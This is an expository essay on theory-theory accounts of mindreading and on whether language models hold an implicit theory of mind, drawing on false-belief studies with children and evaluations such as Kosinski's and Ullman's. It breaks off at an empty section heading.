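# Theory-theory interpretations of mindreading in language models

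## What theory-theory says about understanding other minds

Theory-theory is the view in philosophy and psychology that people's everyday understanding of minds rests on a theory, usually a tacit one, of how mental states cause behaviour. Suppose a woman stops in the street, pats her pockets and walks back to her house. An onlooker will think that she wants her keys and believes she left them inside. According to theory-theory, the onlooker infers this desire and belief much as a scientist infers the existence of a gene or a force, by treating them as hidden causes of something visible.

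Folk psychology is philosophers' name for the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by their beliefs, desires and other mental states. Psychologists more often say "theory of mind", and many use the phrase only as a label for the ability, while theory-theorists mean that an actual theory lies behind it. The same issue now comes up for language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, which can answer many of the questions about story characters that psychologists devised for children. Whether these systems have acquired anything like a theory of minds from text depends a good deal on what counts as such a theory.

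### Folk psychology as a theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) gives the usual minimum requirements for mindreading, or understanding people through their mental states. A mindreader must represent attitudes such as belief and desire, along with their contents, and attribute both to people. The contents matter because believing that the café is open differs from believing that it is shut. A mindreader must also understand how the attitudes relate to one another.

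Theory-theory holds that people understand other minds using a network of general principles. For example, if someone wants something and believes that a certain action will get it, they will, other things being equal, take that action. If someone saw where an object went and has learned nothing about it since, they will believe it is still there. Both principles apply to any person or object, and both concern causes.

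In 1956 Wilfrid Sellars imagined ancestors who could talk only about outward behaviour until one of them, Jones, proposed that inner episodes resembling speech explained what people did. In this story, thoughts start out as theoretical posits. David Lewis later treated the platitudes of everyday psychology as a theory that fixes what mental words mean. Adam Morton coined the name "theory-theory" in 1980 to stress that "folk psychology is a theory" is itself a theory, and not an obviously true one.

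People may follow the principles of folk psychology without being able to state them, as fluent speakers do with grammar. Theory-theorists disagree about whether beliefs are real items inside the head. Jerry Fodor thought they were, while Daniel Dennett held that belief talk captures useful patterns in behaviour and that beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity. Theorists of both kinds assume that folk psychology exists to predict and explain. People predict by reasoning from mental states to an action, and explain by reasoning from an action back to the mental states.

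Simulation theory is the main rival account of how humans understand other minds. It holds that people understand others roughly by putting themselves in the other's place, without relying on a theory at the core. *A Bayesian Framework for False Belief Reasoning in Children* (Asakura and Inui, 2016) combines the two accounts in a single model.

### The Maxi task

Most of the evidence about children comes from their answers to one kind of story. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a different cupboard. The children are asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

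This is a false-belief task, a story in which a character misses a change, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. The belief has to be false for the answer to be very informative. If the chocolate had stayed put, a child could answer correctly by saying where it is, without thinking about Maxi at all. When Maxi's belief is false, saying where the chocolate is and saying where Maxi thinks it is give different answers.

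Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the task in 1983. Their abstract, reproduced in *Theory of Mind* on the online catalogue PsychTable, reports that none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the original location in both of the stories they saw, compared with 57% of 4–6-year-olds and 86% of 6–9-year-olds. Forgetting explains few of the 4–6-year-olds' errors, because they had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of those cases.

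In the next part of the stories, the character wanted either to deceive a rival about the object's location or to tell a friend the truth. A character who is wrong about the location and means to lie will send the rival to where the object really is. Children who had correctly said where the character would search also worked out both the lie and the honest answer 85% of the time, regardless of age. So these children were combining the character's false belief with a new intention to reach a prediction they could not have made from either alone, as one would expect of somebody using a theory.

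Researchers later ran many versions of the task, and *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies with 591 experimental conditions. Children were wrong more than 80% of the time at 30 months and half the time at 44 months. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 2.94 with each further year, which implies that 56-month-olds were right 74.6% of the time. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Children up to about 41 months scored reliably below that, and children from about 48 months scored reliably above it.

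The below-chance scores suggest that three-year-olds have a different, simpler conception of what makes people act. If they were merely confused, they would guess, but the typical three-year-old says fairly consistently that Maxi will go to where the chocolate really is. Wellman and colleagues also found no significant difference between asking where Maxi would look, what he would think, what he would say or what he would know. Children did no better on their own past false beliefs than on other people's. Four changes to the task did help, such as presenting the chocolate's move as a deliberate trick on Maxi, but they helped younger and older children about equally, and children still shifted from wrong answers to right ones with age. That counts against the suggestion that three-year-olds fully understand belief and are only confused by the way adults ask about it.

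*Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) describes a long-standing split between empiricists, who take the change in children's performance at around age four to mark the acquisition of a concept of belief, and nativists, who deny this. The nativists gained support when researchers reported that infants of 13 to 25 months pass nonverbal versions of the task, which typically measure how long or in which direction the infant looks. Some of that evidence now seems weaker. A 2025 study by 123 authors tested whether toddlers anticipate an action differently depending on whether the actor knows something or is ignorant of it. It found a difference among the 703 adults tested but not among the 521 toddlers.

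Older children could also pass the test without using a concept of belief. With only two cupboards, a child could answer correctly every time by following the rule that people who did not see what happened will get it wrong.

### Three versions of the theory

Theory-theorists agree that a theory of mind underlies these answers and disagree about what kind of theory it is and where it comes from.

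On the modular version, the theory is held in a mental mechanism that deals only with minds. In Fodor's original account, a module is also unaffected by general knowledge held elsewhere in the mind. Fodor took the module to contain connected, sentence-like principles about mental states. Many modularists think that humans inherit the mechanism, with its core concepts built in, and that experience only triggers and tunes it. Others think that each child acquires it. Cecilia Heyes compares it to reading, a specialised skill that people learn from their culture and that natural selection did not design. The modular version therefore requires mental-state concepts, causal principles connecting them, and a mechanism reserved for their use, but nobody needs to have worked out the principles from evidence.

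In the child-as-scientist version of theory-theory, each child builds a theory of mind and revises it as scientists do, by collecting and weighing evidence and giving up hypotheses that fit it badly. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended this version in a 1992 paper, *Why the child's theory of mind really is a theory*. It is the most demanding of the three versions because it makes claims about both the theory children end up with and how they arrive at it. Leslie (2000) objects that the concept of belief comes before any theory about beliefs, although people may well form opinions about when beliefs turn out to be false.

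The third version replaces laws with models. Someone who uses a model of Fred has an internal structure whose parts correspond to Fred's beliefs, desires and actions, and affect each other in similar ways. They can use the same model to predict what Fred will do when he finds the café closed and to explain why he went there. The model need not contain anything like a sentence, and people can adjust it to a particular case, which is hard to do with a fixed list of laws. Some versions add that the brain improves its models by reducing the error in their predictions, but the essential requirement is that the model's structure match that of the thing it stands for.

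This third version is easy to misuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Marc Slors's warning about what he calls the model-model fallacy. A researcher finds that a model using beliefs and desires fits some piece of social behaviour, and concludes that the brain runs such a model. The fit alone does not establish this, since a process that attributes no mental states might produce the same behaviour.

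### Static and dynamic features

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if we separate the features a theory has at a given moment from the features of its history. In *Reconstructing constructivism* (2012), Gopnik and Wellman describe intuitive theories in terms of structure, function and dynamics. Structure and function are static, so an examiner could check for them in a single afternoon, whereas dynamics show up only over months and years.

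Coherence is one static feature of a theory. Its parts depend on each other, so abilities that rest on it should appear and disappear together. Gopnik and Wellman insist that the case for a change at around age four never rested on false-belief tasks alone. Passing those tasks correlates closely with realising that one's own beliefs have changed and that appearances can differ from reality. In a training study from 1997, three-year-olds trained on belief also got better at saying how they knew things, another skill that involves understanding minds. They did not get better at number conservation, the understanding that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change their number.

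Theories are also abstract. A child who knows that different people want different things can apply that knowledge to people she has never met, which she couldn't do if she knew only that a particular person wants a particular toy frog. People can learn such generalizations before they have learned many particulars. Suppose that every marble from one bag is red and every marble from the next is blue. By the third bag, most people will expect all its marbles to match, even before they know the colour. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this an overhypothesis, a hypothesis about which hypotheses are likely.

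The third static feature is that the theory posits causes. Gopnik and Wellman rely on an interventionist account of causation, in which if A directly causes B, then changing A will, other things being equal, change the probability of B. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but cleaning the fingers doesn't reduce the risk of cancer. Someone with a causal theory of minds can work out what Maxi would have done had he seen his mother move the chocolate, and what he will do if they tell him she moved it. Gopnik and Wellman suggest that infants might pass looking-time tests without a theory, by predicting behavior without understanding its causes, much as the astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict the positions of the stars fairly well but could not explain them.

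The dynamic features of a theory are its revision in response to counterevidence and the intermediate stages that revision produces. Preschoolers come to understand minds in stages. In American, Australian and German samples, they learn, in this order, that people can want different things, believe different things, be ignorant of a fact, believe something false, and hide a feeling.

If children build the theory from evidence, then different evidence should change how the theory develops, and it seems to. Chinese children understand ignorance before they understand that beliefs can differ, while American children learn these in the opposite order. Chinese parents talk to small children mostly about knowing, while American parents talk more about thinking. Deaf children of hearing parents have much less conversation than hearing children. They go through the same five steps, but take 12 to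 15 years rather than five or six. Deaf children whose parents sign with them from birth show no such delay. A nativist can reply that conversation merely triggers what was already there, but this explains the delay better than it explains the difference in order.

Individual children also answer less consistently than the averages suggest. In one study, almost 50 preschoolers answered 20 to 30 false-belief questions each. All but three were mostly right or mostly wrong, but every child gave some right and some wrong answers. Gopnik and Wellman interpret this mixture as a sign that the children are still learning. On their view, a child who holds several hypotheses with different degrees of confidence will sometimes answer from a less favoured one. This interpretation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because inconsistent answers alone no longer count against it.

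### The forward model and its inversion

For its first two decades the child-as-scientist view had no precise account of the learning it described, and Gopnik and Wellman admit as much in 2012. Their remedy comes from probability theory, and it begins with what this field calls a forward model, the part of a theory of mind that goes from mental states to a predicted action. In symbols it is

P(action | belief, desire),

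the probability of an action given what the person believes and wants. Mental-state inference runs the other way, from an observed action back to the beliefs or desires behind it. No second theory is necessary for this. Bayes' rule turns the forward model round:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, the probability of the belief and desire before anyone saw the action. A combination of belief and desire is credible after an action to the extent that it was credible beforehand and would have made the action likely.

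Take Maxi, and assume for now that he certainly wants his chocolate. An observer thinks it 0.7 probable that Maxi believes the chocolate is in the old cupboard, and 0.3 that he believes it is in the new one, perhaps because he might have overheard his mother. The observer also thinks that Maxi will go to the cupboard where he believes the chocolate is with probability 0.9, and to the other one with probability 0.1. There are two ways for him to end up at the old cupboard: he believes the chocolate is there and acts on it, or he believes it is in the new cupboard and slips up. So

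P(goes to old cupboard) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Now Maxi walks to the old cupboard. The probability that he believes the chocolate is there becomes

P(believes old | goes to old) = (0.7 × 0.9) / 0.66 ≈ 0.95.

The same forward model yields both the prediction and the inference, and both use the 0.9, so changing it changes both. If the observer thinks Maxi is careless and lowers it to 0.6, the prediction falls to 0.54 and the inferred belief to about 0.78. A person who answers both questions from one theory therefore cannot choose the two answers independently.

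Cognitive scientists at MIT have built working models of this kind. The earliest, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), inverted a model of a roughly rational agent to infer its goal, and used the same model to predict what the agent would do in new situations. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the approach to agents who act on beliefs as well as desires. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended it to jointly infer what an agent believes, wants and perceives from how it moves.

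The joint inference matters because an action alone seldom shows what someone believes. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that Maxi is trying to avoid chocolate, independent of where he believes it is. If he is avoiding it, he goes to the cupboard where he thinks it is not, again with probability 0.9. Because his desire is now uncertain, seeing him at the old cupboard raises the probability that he believes the chocolate is there to only about 0.87, compared with 0.95 in the earlier calculation.

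Young children are often better at explaining why a character went to the wrong place than at predicting where the character will go. This seems awkward for theory-theory, because if prediction and explanation come from one theory, children should be about equally good at both. The arithmetic also helps here. Suppose a child gives only a 0.1 probability to Maxi's believing in the old cupboard, with everything else as in the first calculation. This child wrongly predicts the new cupboard, with a probability of 0.82. When Maxi then goes to the old one, the probability of the false belief rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and "he thinks it's there" becomes as good an explanation as any. The figures are invented, so the example shows only that one theory could produce such a gap. A child with two unconnected habits, one for predicting and one for explaining, could produce it too.

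## What would count as an implicit theory in a language model

Psychologists must rely almost entirely on a child's answers to work out whether the child has one theory or two unconnected habits. Researchers studying a language model can also examine its internal workings. A language model is a neural network, a huge mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (usually a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the function's internal settings, called weights, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a vast collection of text. A chatbot writes an answer by repeating this prediction, one token at a time.

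Activations are the numbers that a network computes at each layer for each word of a text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information from them. A researcher could run a thousand stories through a model and train a probe to identify, from the activations alone, the stories in which the character has a false belief. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it when it answers. To find out, researchers intervene by changing some of the activations during a run and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. If they shift the activations from "Maxi missed the move" towards "Maxi saw the move", a model that uses this information should answer that Maxi will look in the new cupboard.

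### Fitting a theory and holding one

A theory can describe a system's answers perfectly without describing how the system produces them. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. If the cats all have pointed ears and slit pupils, and the dogs all have floppy ears and round pupils, the network's answers fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well. A picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils could eliminate one rule, but it wouldn't reveal what happens inside the network. Similarly, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a real vision model that was good at recognising horses was responding to a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training collection.

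At the opposite extreme, a system may hold a theory explicitly, as a list of statements that it consults. Some older AI programs work this way, but neural networks contain no such list. A chatbot can write "people act on what they believe" when someone asks about human behaviour, yet it might use no such principle when it answers a question about Maxi.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, attribute much of the disagreement about whether language models have theory of mind to a confusion between matching people's answers and matching their computation. A lookup table of products gives the right answer to 7 × 8 without multiplying anything. Researchers who say that a model has theory of mind may mean only that it gives the answers people give, or that it also reaches them by the computation people use. They may mean, more specifically,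 that this computation is a theory of how mental states cause actions, which people run in reverse to infer mental states from actions. Favourable and unfavourable conclusions about language models can both be right, because most of the favourable ones rest on matching answers, while most of the unfavourable ones come from altered stories meant to expose a different computation.

Hu and colleagues define all of this by comparison with people, but a language model's theory need not be the same as a human one. If simulation theory is right about people, a model could have a theory of minds even though people don't.

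### One state behind many inferences

Few people can state the principles that theory-theorists attribute to them, so theory-theory needs a kind of knowledge that requires more than behaving as the theory predicts but less than being able to state it. W. V. Quine raised a difficulty for this idea in 1970, in response to Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know a grammar. Many sets of rules will fit what a speaker says, and if she can state none of them, it is unclear what makes one set the one that guides her.

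Gareth Evans's answer relies on a toy language. Wright (1986) describes this language in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* and then uses it against Evans. Its ten names and ten predicates form 100 sentences, such as "John is bald". One theory of its meaning simply lists what each sentence means. A more compact theory has 21 axioms, one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining names with predicates. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so testing a fluent speaker on the 100 sentences could not show which theory the speaker knows.

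Evans proposed looking at what causes a speaker's understanding. A speaker tacitly knows the compact theory if she has 20 internal states, one for each word, and her understanding of any sentence comes from two of them. A speaker who knew only the list would have 100 separate states. Unlike her, the speaker with 20 states should understand combinations she has never heard, once she has learned all the words. If illness makes her forget the word "bald", she should also stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it.

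On Martin Davies's general account of tacit knowledge, a system tacitly holds a principle of a theory when one internal state causally explains all the inferences that the theory derives from that principle. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, describes the kind of evidence this calls for. If a person changes one explicit belief that depends on a tacit principle, all the other beliefs that depend on that principle should change correspondingly.

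The same contrast applies to stories about people. For example, 100 short stories could pair each of ten beliefs with each of ten desires, and each story could end with the question of what the character will do. A lookup table stores 100 answers. A different system works out what the character believes and wants, then uses a single mechanism to pick whatever action would satisfy the desire if the belief were true. That mechanism is the system's shared state for the generalization that people act on what they believe.

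Both systems get all 100 stories right. If a researcher deletes one entry from the table, she loses one answer, but if she disables the mechanism, every prediction of an action goes wrong, although the system can still report what each character believes. She could also alter the mechanism so that it treats each belief as its opposite. The system would then predict that Maxi will go to the new cupboard and that a woman who thinks the café is shut will go there for lunch. Adding an eleventh belief would require ten new table entries but no change to the mechanism. Real networks can fall anywhere between these extremes, for example with one mechanism for stories about hidden objects and another for stories about lies.

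Tacit knowledge of this sort is much less than belief. Evans compared it to the state of a rat that avoids a food because the food once made it sick. A person who believes that the food is poisonous may also avoid it, but she may use that belief for other purposes, such as keeping the food from her family or taking a little every day to build up resistance. The rat's state has only one use, and Evans thought the same was true of tacit knowledge of an axiom. Crediting a language model with a tacit theory of minds therefore does not by itself imply that it has beliefs about minds.

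Wright objects that the evidence Evans asks for supports only a claim about causal structure. Someone could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that a single state underlies all the sentences containing "John", without saying that this state concerns what "John" refers to. The objection also applies to language models, since a researcher might find a component that affects hundreds of a model's answers about people and have no good reason to label it "people act on what they believe". To justify the label, the researcher would have to use it to predict how the component behaves in stories they haven't tried yet.

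Heal objects that the account counts too many things as tacit theories. Suppose a man carried a spare heart inside him, could feed it pretend inputs, and used the results to predict how other people's hearts would behave. Each feature of the spare heart, such as its size or the strength of its muscle, would help produce a whole group of related predictions, so by the Evans–Davies standard he would have a tacit theory of hearts. In the same way, someone who understands others by running her own mind on pretend beliefs would have a tacit theory of minds, and the dispute between theory-theory and simulation theory would disappear.

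Davies (1994) had anticipated this danger in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, and suggested that a mechanism embodies a theory of minds only if the states it connects are themselves about mental states. A state with the content "Maxi believes the chocolate is in the old cupboard" meets this condition, but a pretend belief with the content "the chocolate is in the old cupboard" does not. Heal doubts that the condition saves the distinction for people, because anyone who predicts Maxi's behaviour has to start with a thought about what Maxi believes and end with a thought about what Maxi will do. The condition is still useful for language models because it gives researchers something definite to look for. A model with an implicit theory of minds should have internal states that distinguish what Maxi believes from what is true and that feed into its predictions.

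### Tacit knowledge in a neural network

Davies argued in 1990 that neural networks of the usual kind could not have tacit knowledge. He required that a system's inputs and outputs mean something, that a single internal factor process all inputs that share a meaning, and that those inputs also share a physical property that triggers this factor. He thought networks would fail the last condition, because the activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the network has nothing constant to respond to.

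Budding replies that a network doesn't need identical patterns. Language models first turn each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. If "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" produce similar patterns, later layers can handle both in the same way.

Whether they do is an empirical question. Budding's main evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They took sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", corrupted the model's activations until it no longer answered "Paris", and then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. Activations in certain middle layers mattered most. They then changed the weights in one of those layers so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The new location mostly carried over to paraphrases, and unrelated facts mostly stayed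 the same. A model that had memorised each sentence separately would have changed its answer to only one sentence.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases or affected something unrelated, perhaps because the same parts of a network are used in many different computations. When Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023, they got the same results but found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the restoring method may not show where a model stores a fact. In *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, Budding says one could write an entire dissertation on how to make sure that an effect is really due to the intervention.

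Folk psychology is also very different from the location of the Eiffel Tower, which is one fact with one answer. The principle that "people act on what they believe" has to yield a different action for each belief and desire in a story, including ones that appear in no training text. Meng and colleagues' result makes it plausible that a language model can hold something tacitly, which Davies had denied, but it is not evidence of what any model holds about minds.

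Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, go further than Budding. They argue that discoveries about the inner workings of language models make it increasingly hard to maintain that these systems merely imitate linguistic patterns, but that the discoveries support this conclusion only within a theoretical account of understanding. That seems right, and it is why the definition of tacit knowledge matters so much. A diagram of a network's components can't show whether the network has a theory of minds without an account of what such a theory would look like in a network.

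### What text could supply

If a language model has an implicit theory of minds, the content of that theory must have come mostly from text. David Lewis's view of mental words, on which everyday platitudes about the mind fix what they mean, suggests how this could happen. Take two platitudes: a person who sees chocolate go into a cupboard comes to believe it is there, and a person who wants chocolate and believes it is in a cupboard goes to that cupboard. Lewis joins all such platitudes into one long statement. He then removes the mental words and puts variables in their place, a technique he took from Frank Ramsey. The result for this tiny theory is roughly:

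There are states x and y such that seeing chocolate go into a cupboard causes x, and x and y together cause going to that cupboard.

In symbols, a theory T(belief, desire), which may also mention seeing and going, becomes

∃x ∃y T(x, y),

where ∃ means "there is". This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. Belief is then whatever plays the part of x, and desire whatever plays the part of y. With only two platitudes, many things could fill these roles, but each further platitude narrows them down. The sentence contains no description of what a belief feels like or what it is made of. All of its content lies in how the states connect with one another, with what people perceive and with what they do.

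Text is full of such connections. Some writers state them outright, but far more take them for granted, as in "she thought the shop was still open, so she hurried". A learner who picked up enough of them would have the content of Lewis's theory without observing a belief, much as physics students learn what an electron is without seeing one.

That argument concerns where the content could come from, and it leaves much open. A model could store every platitude as a separate string of words, and it would then have Lewis's theory only in the sense that a library has it. Lewis's roles are also causal, and it is debatable whether a system can learn what causes what from text alone. Ordinary writing may not contain exactly the theory Lewis had in mind, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that claims about the platitudes are claims about what people commonly believe, and that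 Lewis simply assumed that common sense defines mental states by their causal roles. A model trained on what people write may have learned something messier, or something that differs between cultures' texts.

### Rival explanations of correct answers

A language model that answers most questions about story characters correctly may have one abstract theory, a set of principles about beliefs, desires and actions that it applies to every kind of story. It may instead have many narrow models, each of which works only for its own kind of story. One might cover objects that somebody moves, another boxes with wrong labels and another broken promises. A child with separate habits for predicting and for explaining behavior would be a small human example of this second possibility.

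The philosopher Justin Tiehen defends the word-association account, according to which a model answers from statistical relations among words, including words for mental states, without representing mental states as causes. According to this account, "thinks", "left the room" and the name of the first container tend to occur together in stories with a certain ending, and this pattern is enough for the model to produce that ending.

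A model might also rely on a general record of which people, objects and places go together and how that changes, which it needs to follow any story. It could answer the question about Maxi correctly by returning the last place where Maxi and the chocolate were together, without needing to represent a belief. The same method would give the chocolate's location in a photograph of the open cupboard taken before the chocolate moved, even though a photograph has no beliefs.

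Daniel Hutto proposed the narrative practice hypothesis as an account of human beings, but it seems very well suited to a system trained on stories. Hutto holds that children learn to understand reasons by hearing and telling stories with help from their caregivers. The stories show how beliefs, desires, hopes and fears fit together in people's lives. Children gain a practical skill whose order comes from the stories around them, so they don't need a set of rules in their heads. Hutto also holds that people explain an action by telling more of the person's story until the action makes sense, not by predicting it in reverse.

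The five explanations lead to different expectations about a model that gives mostly correct answers. In the table, transfer means success on situations or questions that did not appear in the model's training, and consistency means agreement between its predictions of actions and its inferences about mental states.

| Explanation | Transfer | Consistency | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abstract theory | Across story types and across question types | High, even in unfamiliar stories and even where the answers are wrong | Shared states for beliefs and desires; an intervention on one shifts every answer that depends on it |
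| Many narrow models | To new names and objects within a story type, but seldom to another type | High within a story type at best | Separate mechanisms; an intervention affects one story type |
| Word association | Wherever the wording is similar, even if the situation is not | Only where the usual wordings happen to agree | States that follow wording, with none that stand for a belief as a cause |
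| General tracking | To any story that turns on who was present and what was where | Reasonable for locations, poor where desires matter | States that link people, objects and places, and do the same work in stories without minds |
| Narrative know-how | To stories that resemble familiar ones | Prediction and explanation can come apart | No states that do the work of general principles |

Transfer needs to be tested with particular care, because a model can transfer between types of story, such as from hidden chocolate to mislabelled boxes, but fail to transfer between types of question, such as from "what does Maxi think?" to "what will Maxi do?", or the reverse. Consistency matters because a model can be consistent without being right. Suppose a model wrongly took Maxi to be careless, but did so both when predicting his walk to the cupboard and when working out his belief from it. That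 model would look more like it had a theory than one that scored better but contradicted itself.

General tracking is the hardest alternative to distinguish from a theory, because a system with a theory of minds would also need to keep track of people and objects. Finding a tracking mechanism therefore doesn't favor either explanation. Tests can better distinguish the two when what a character saw is a poor guide to what the character believes. For example, Maxi might not see his chocolate being moved but hear about it from his sister, or infer it from the chocolate on his mother's fingers. A record of who was present gives the wrong answer in both cases, unless the model also represents how people come to believe things.

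It isn't clear that narrative know-how is a rival to an implicit theory. Overgaard and Michael objected in 2015 that the narrative practice hypothesis can work only if people acquire a theory of mind from stories, not just a practical skill. The Evans–Davies account makes their objection precise. If a reader can follow entirely new plots because one internal state does the same job in all of them, her know-how is a tacit theory, whatever its origin. If she relies only on similarity to stories she already knows, she should make mistakes when the plot is strange, even if the beliefs in it are simple. Hutto can reply that the skill rests on non-representational capacities that develop through interaction with other people. That reply defends his account of children better than it supports an account of language models, which learn from stories without caregivers.

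The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2025 revision describes current language models' folk-psychological abilities as limited and superficial, because their performance often drops when a story becomes more complex or its format changes. It attributes their successes to regularities in the language of folk psychology and rules out anything like an inborn module for understanding minds. It leaves open whether their performance amounts to genuine competence.

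The evidence for this verdict comes from models' answers, much of it from GPT-4, which was released in 2023. It therefore bears on transfer and hardly at all on internal structure. The appeal to linguistic regularities is also less conclusive than it seems. No one supposes that a language model starts out with a theory of minds, and on the child-as-scientist view children don't start out with a finished one either. A model could have learned the regularities by storing them one at a time, or by forming a few general principles that generate them.

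## Altered false-belief stories and the influence of wording

The early case for theory of mind in language models rested mostly on false-belief tasks. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave forty of them to successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models. A 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, roughly the same as six-year-olds. Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning to predict language, which is full of characters who believe and want different things. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues went further the same year, crediting GPT-4 with "a very advanced theory of mind", as Hu and colleagues recount.

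Half of Kosinski's tasks are variants of the Maxi story. The other half are "unexpected contents" tasks, in which a container's label is wrong. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", doesn't look inside, and reads the label. The model should answer "popcorn" when completing a sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and "chocolate" when completing one about what she tells a friend she has found. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021, so it is unlikely to include them.

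A model could still get every false-belief story right by assuming that characters are always wrong, or by repeating what is on the label. In a later version of the same study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) therefore added to each task three control stories in which the character's belief is true. In the first, Sam looks into the bag before reading the label. In the second, the label is correct. In the third, a cousin phones to say that the bag holds popcorn, and Sam believes it. Each story also had a reversed version with popcorn and chocolate swapped. To solve a task, a model had to correctly answer all 16 questions about the task's eight stories.

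Under these rules, the score of the last version of GPT-3 fell from 90% to 20%. Revising the stories accounted for 30 points of the fall and adding the controls accounted for the other 40, so much of its earlier success did not depend on what the character knew. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. It solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the Maxi-type tasks.

Kosinski also reports that models' scores on the two kinds of task correlate almost perfectly (0.98), and takes this to suggest that a single ability lies behind both. This inference seems weak, because the eleven models ranged from GPT-1, released in 2018, to GPT-4, and scores on almost any two language tests will rise together over such a range. The correlation is therefore little evidence about whether GPT-4 handles the two kinds of story in the same way.

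### The transparent bag

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to the first version of Kosinski's paper, which did not yet include controls. Ullman made the bag transparent in the story about Sam and the popcorn but changed little else. The bag still holds popcorn, the label still says "chocolate", and Sam still reads the label.

A theory that people base their beliefs on the evidence they have should correctly predict Sam's belief in both stories. In the original, the label is her only evidence, so she believes that the bag holds chocolate. In the altered story she can see popcorn, and people generally trust what they see over a label. A system that had learned only that characters believe the labels they read would predict the wrong belief when a character had better evidence.

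GPT-3.5 failed this story and three others like it. The table gives the probability it assigned to "chocolate" when completing two sentences, one about what Sam believes is in the bag and the other saying that she is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating ___.

| Story | Believes the bag holds chocolate | Loves eating chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a bag she cannot see into | 99% | 82% |
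| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it is popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |

Ullman also altered a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 still answered that John thinks the cat is in the basket, both when the containers were transparent and when Mark had phoned John to say he was going to move the cat. It also gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, even though Mark had moved it himself.

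Kosinski replied that eight altered stories, made from two of his forty tasks, give little evidence of how often a model fails. GPT-4 handled some of these changes correctly. In Kosinski's own version of the cat story, Mark phones John after the cat is moved, and GPT-4 predicted in all 1,000 runs that John would look in the box. If GPT-4 had only tracked where John and the cat were last together, it would have answered the basket, so it was doing more than that, at least in this story.

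Stories with transparent containers were harder: when Natalie Shapira and colleagues altered many of Kosinski's stories, GPT-4 answered only 18.8% of the transparent-container versions correctly, no better than GPT-3.5. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why by spelling out one step of the reasoning at a time. They used 14 stories and ran each version 20 times. In one story, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating.

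GPT-4 initially scored 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Calling the container "see-through", or adding that anyone can see inside it, made no difference. Adding that Anna looks at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she looks and "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. Saying instead that she recognises what the label says raised accuracy to only 27%, so the sentence's extra length doesn't explain the improvement. Saying that she "visualizes" what is inside raised it to 56%, so a mental word alone doesn't explain it either.

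GPT-4 could usually infer what Anna likes from what she recognised and her delight, but it could not reliably infer that she knew what something was from her looking at it in plain view. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, attribute this to a gap in knowledge of the physical world, arguing that a language model has never seen a transparent bag. But GPT-4 did no better when told that anyone could see inside. It was failing to infer belief from perception, and a theory of mind without that inference lacks one of its basic principles. Pi and colleagues call such inferences arguably crucial parts of theory of mind, though they also think their results rule out superficial pattern matching as the whole explanation of GPT-4's successes.

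### Forty-one open models and the word "thinks"

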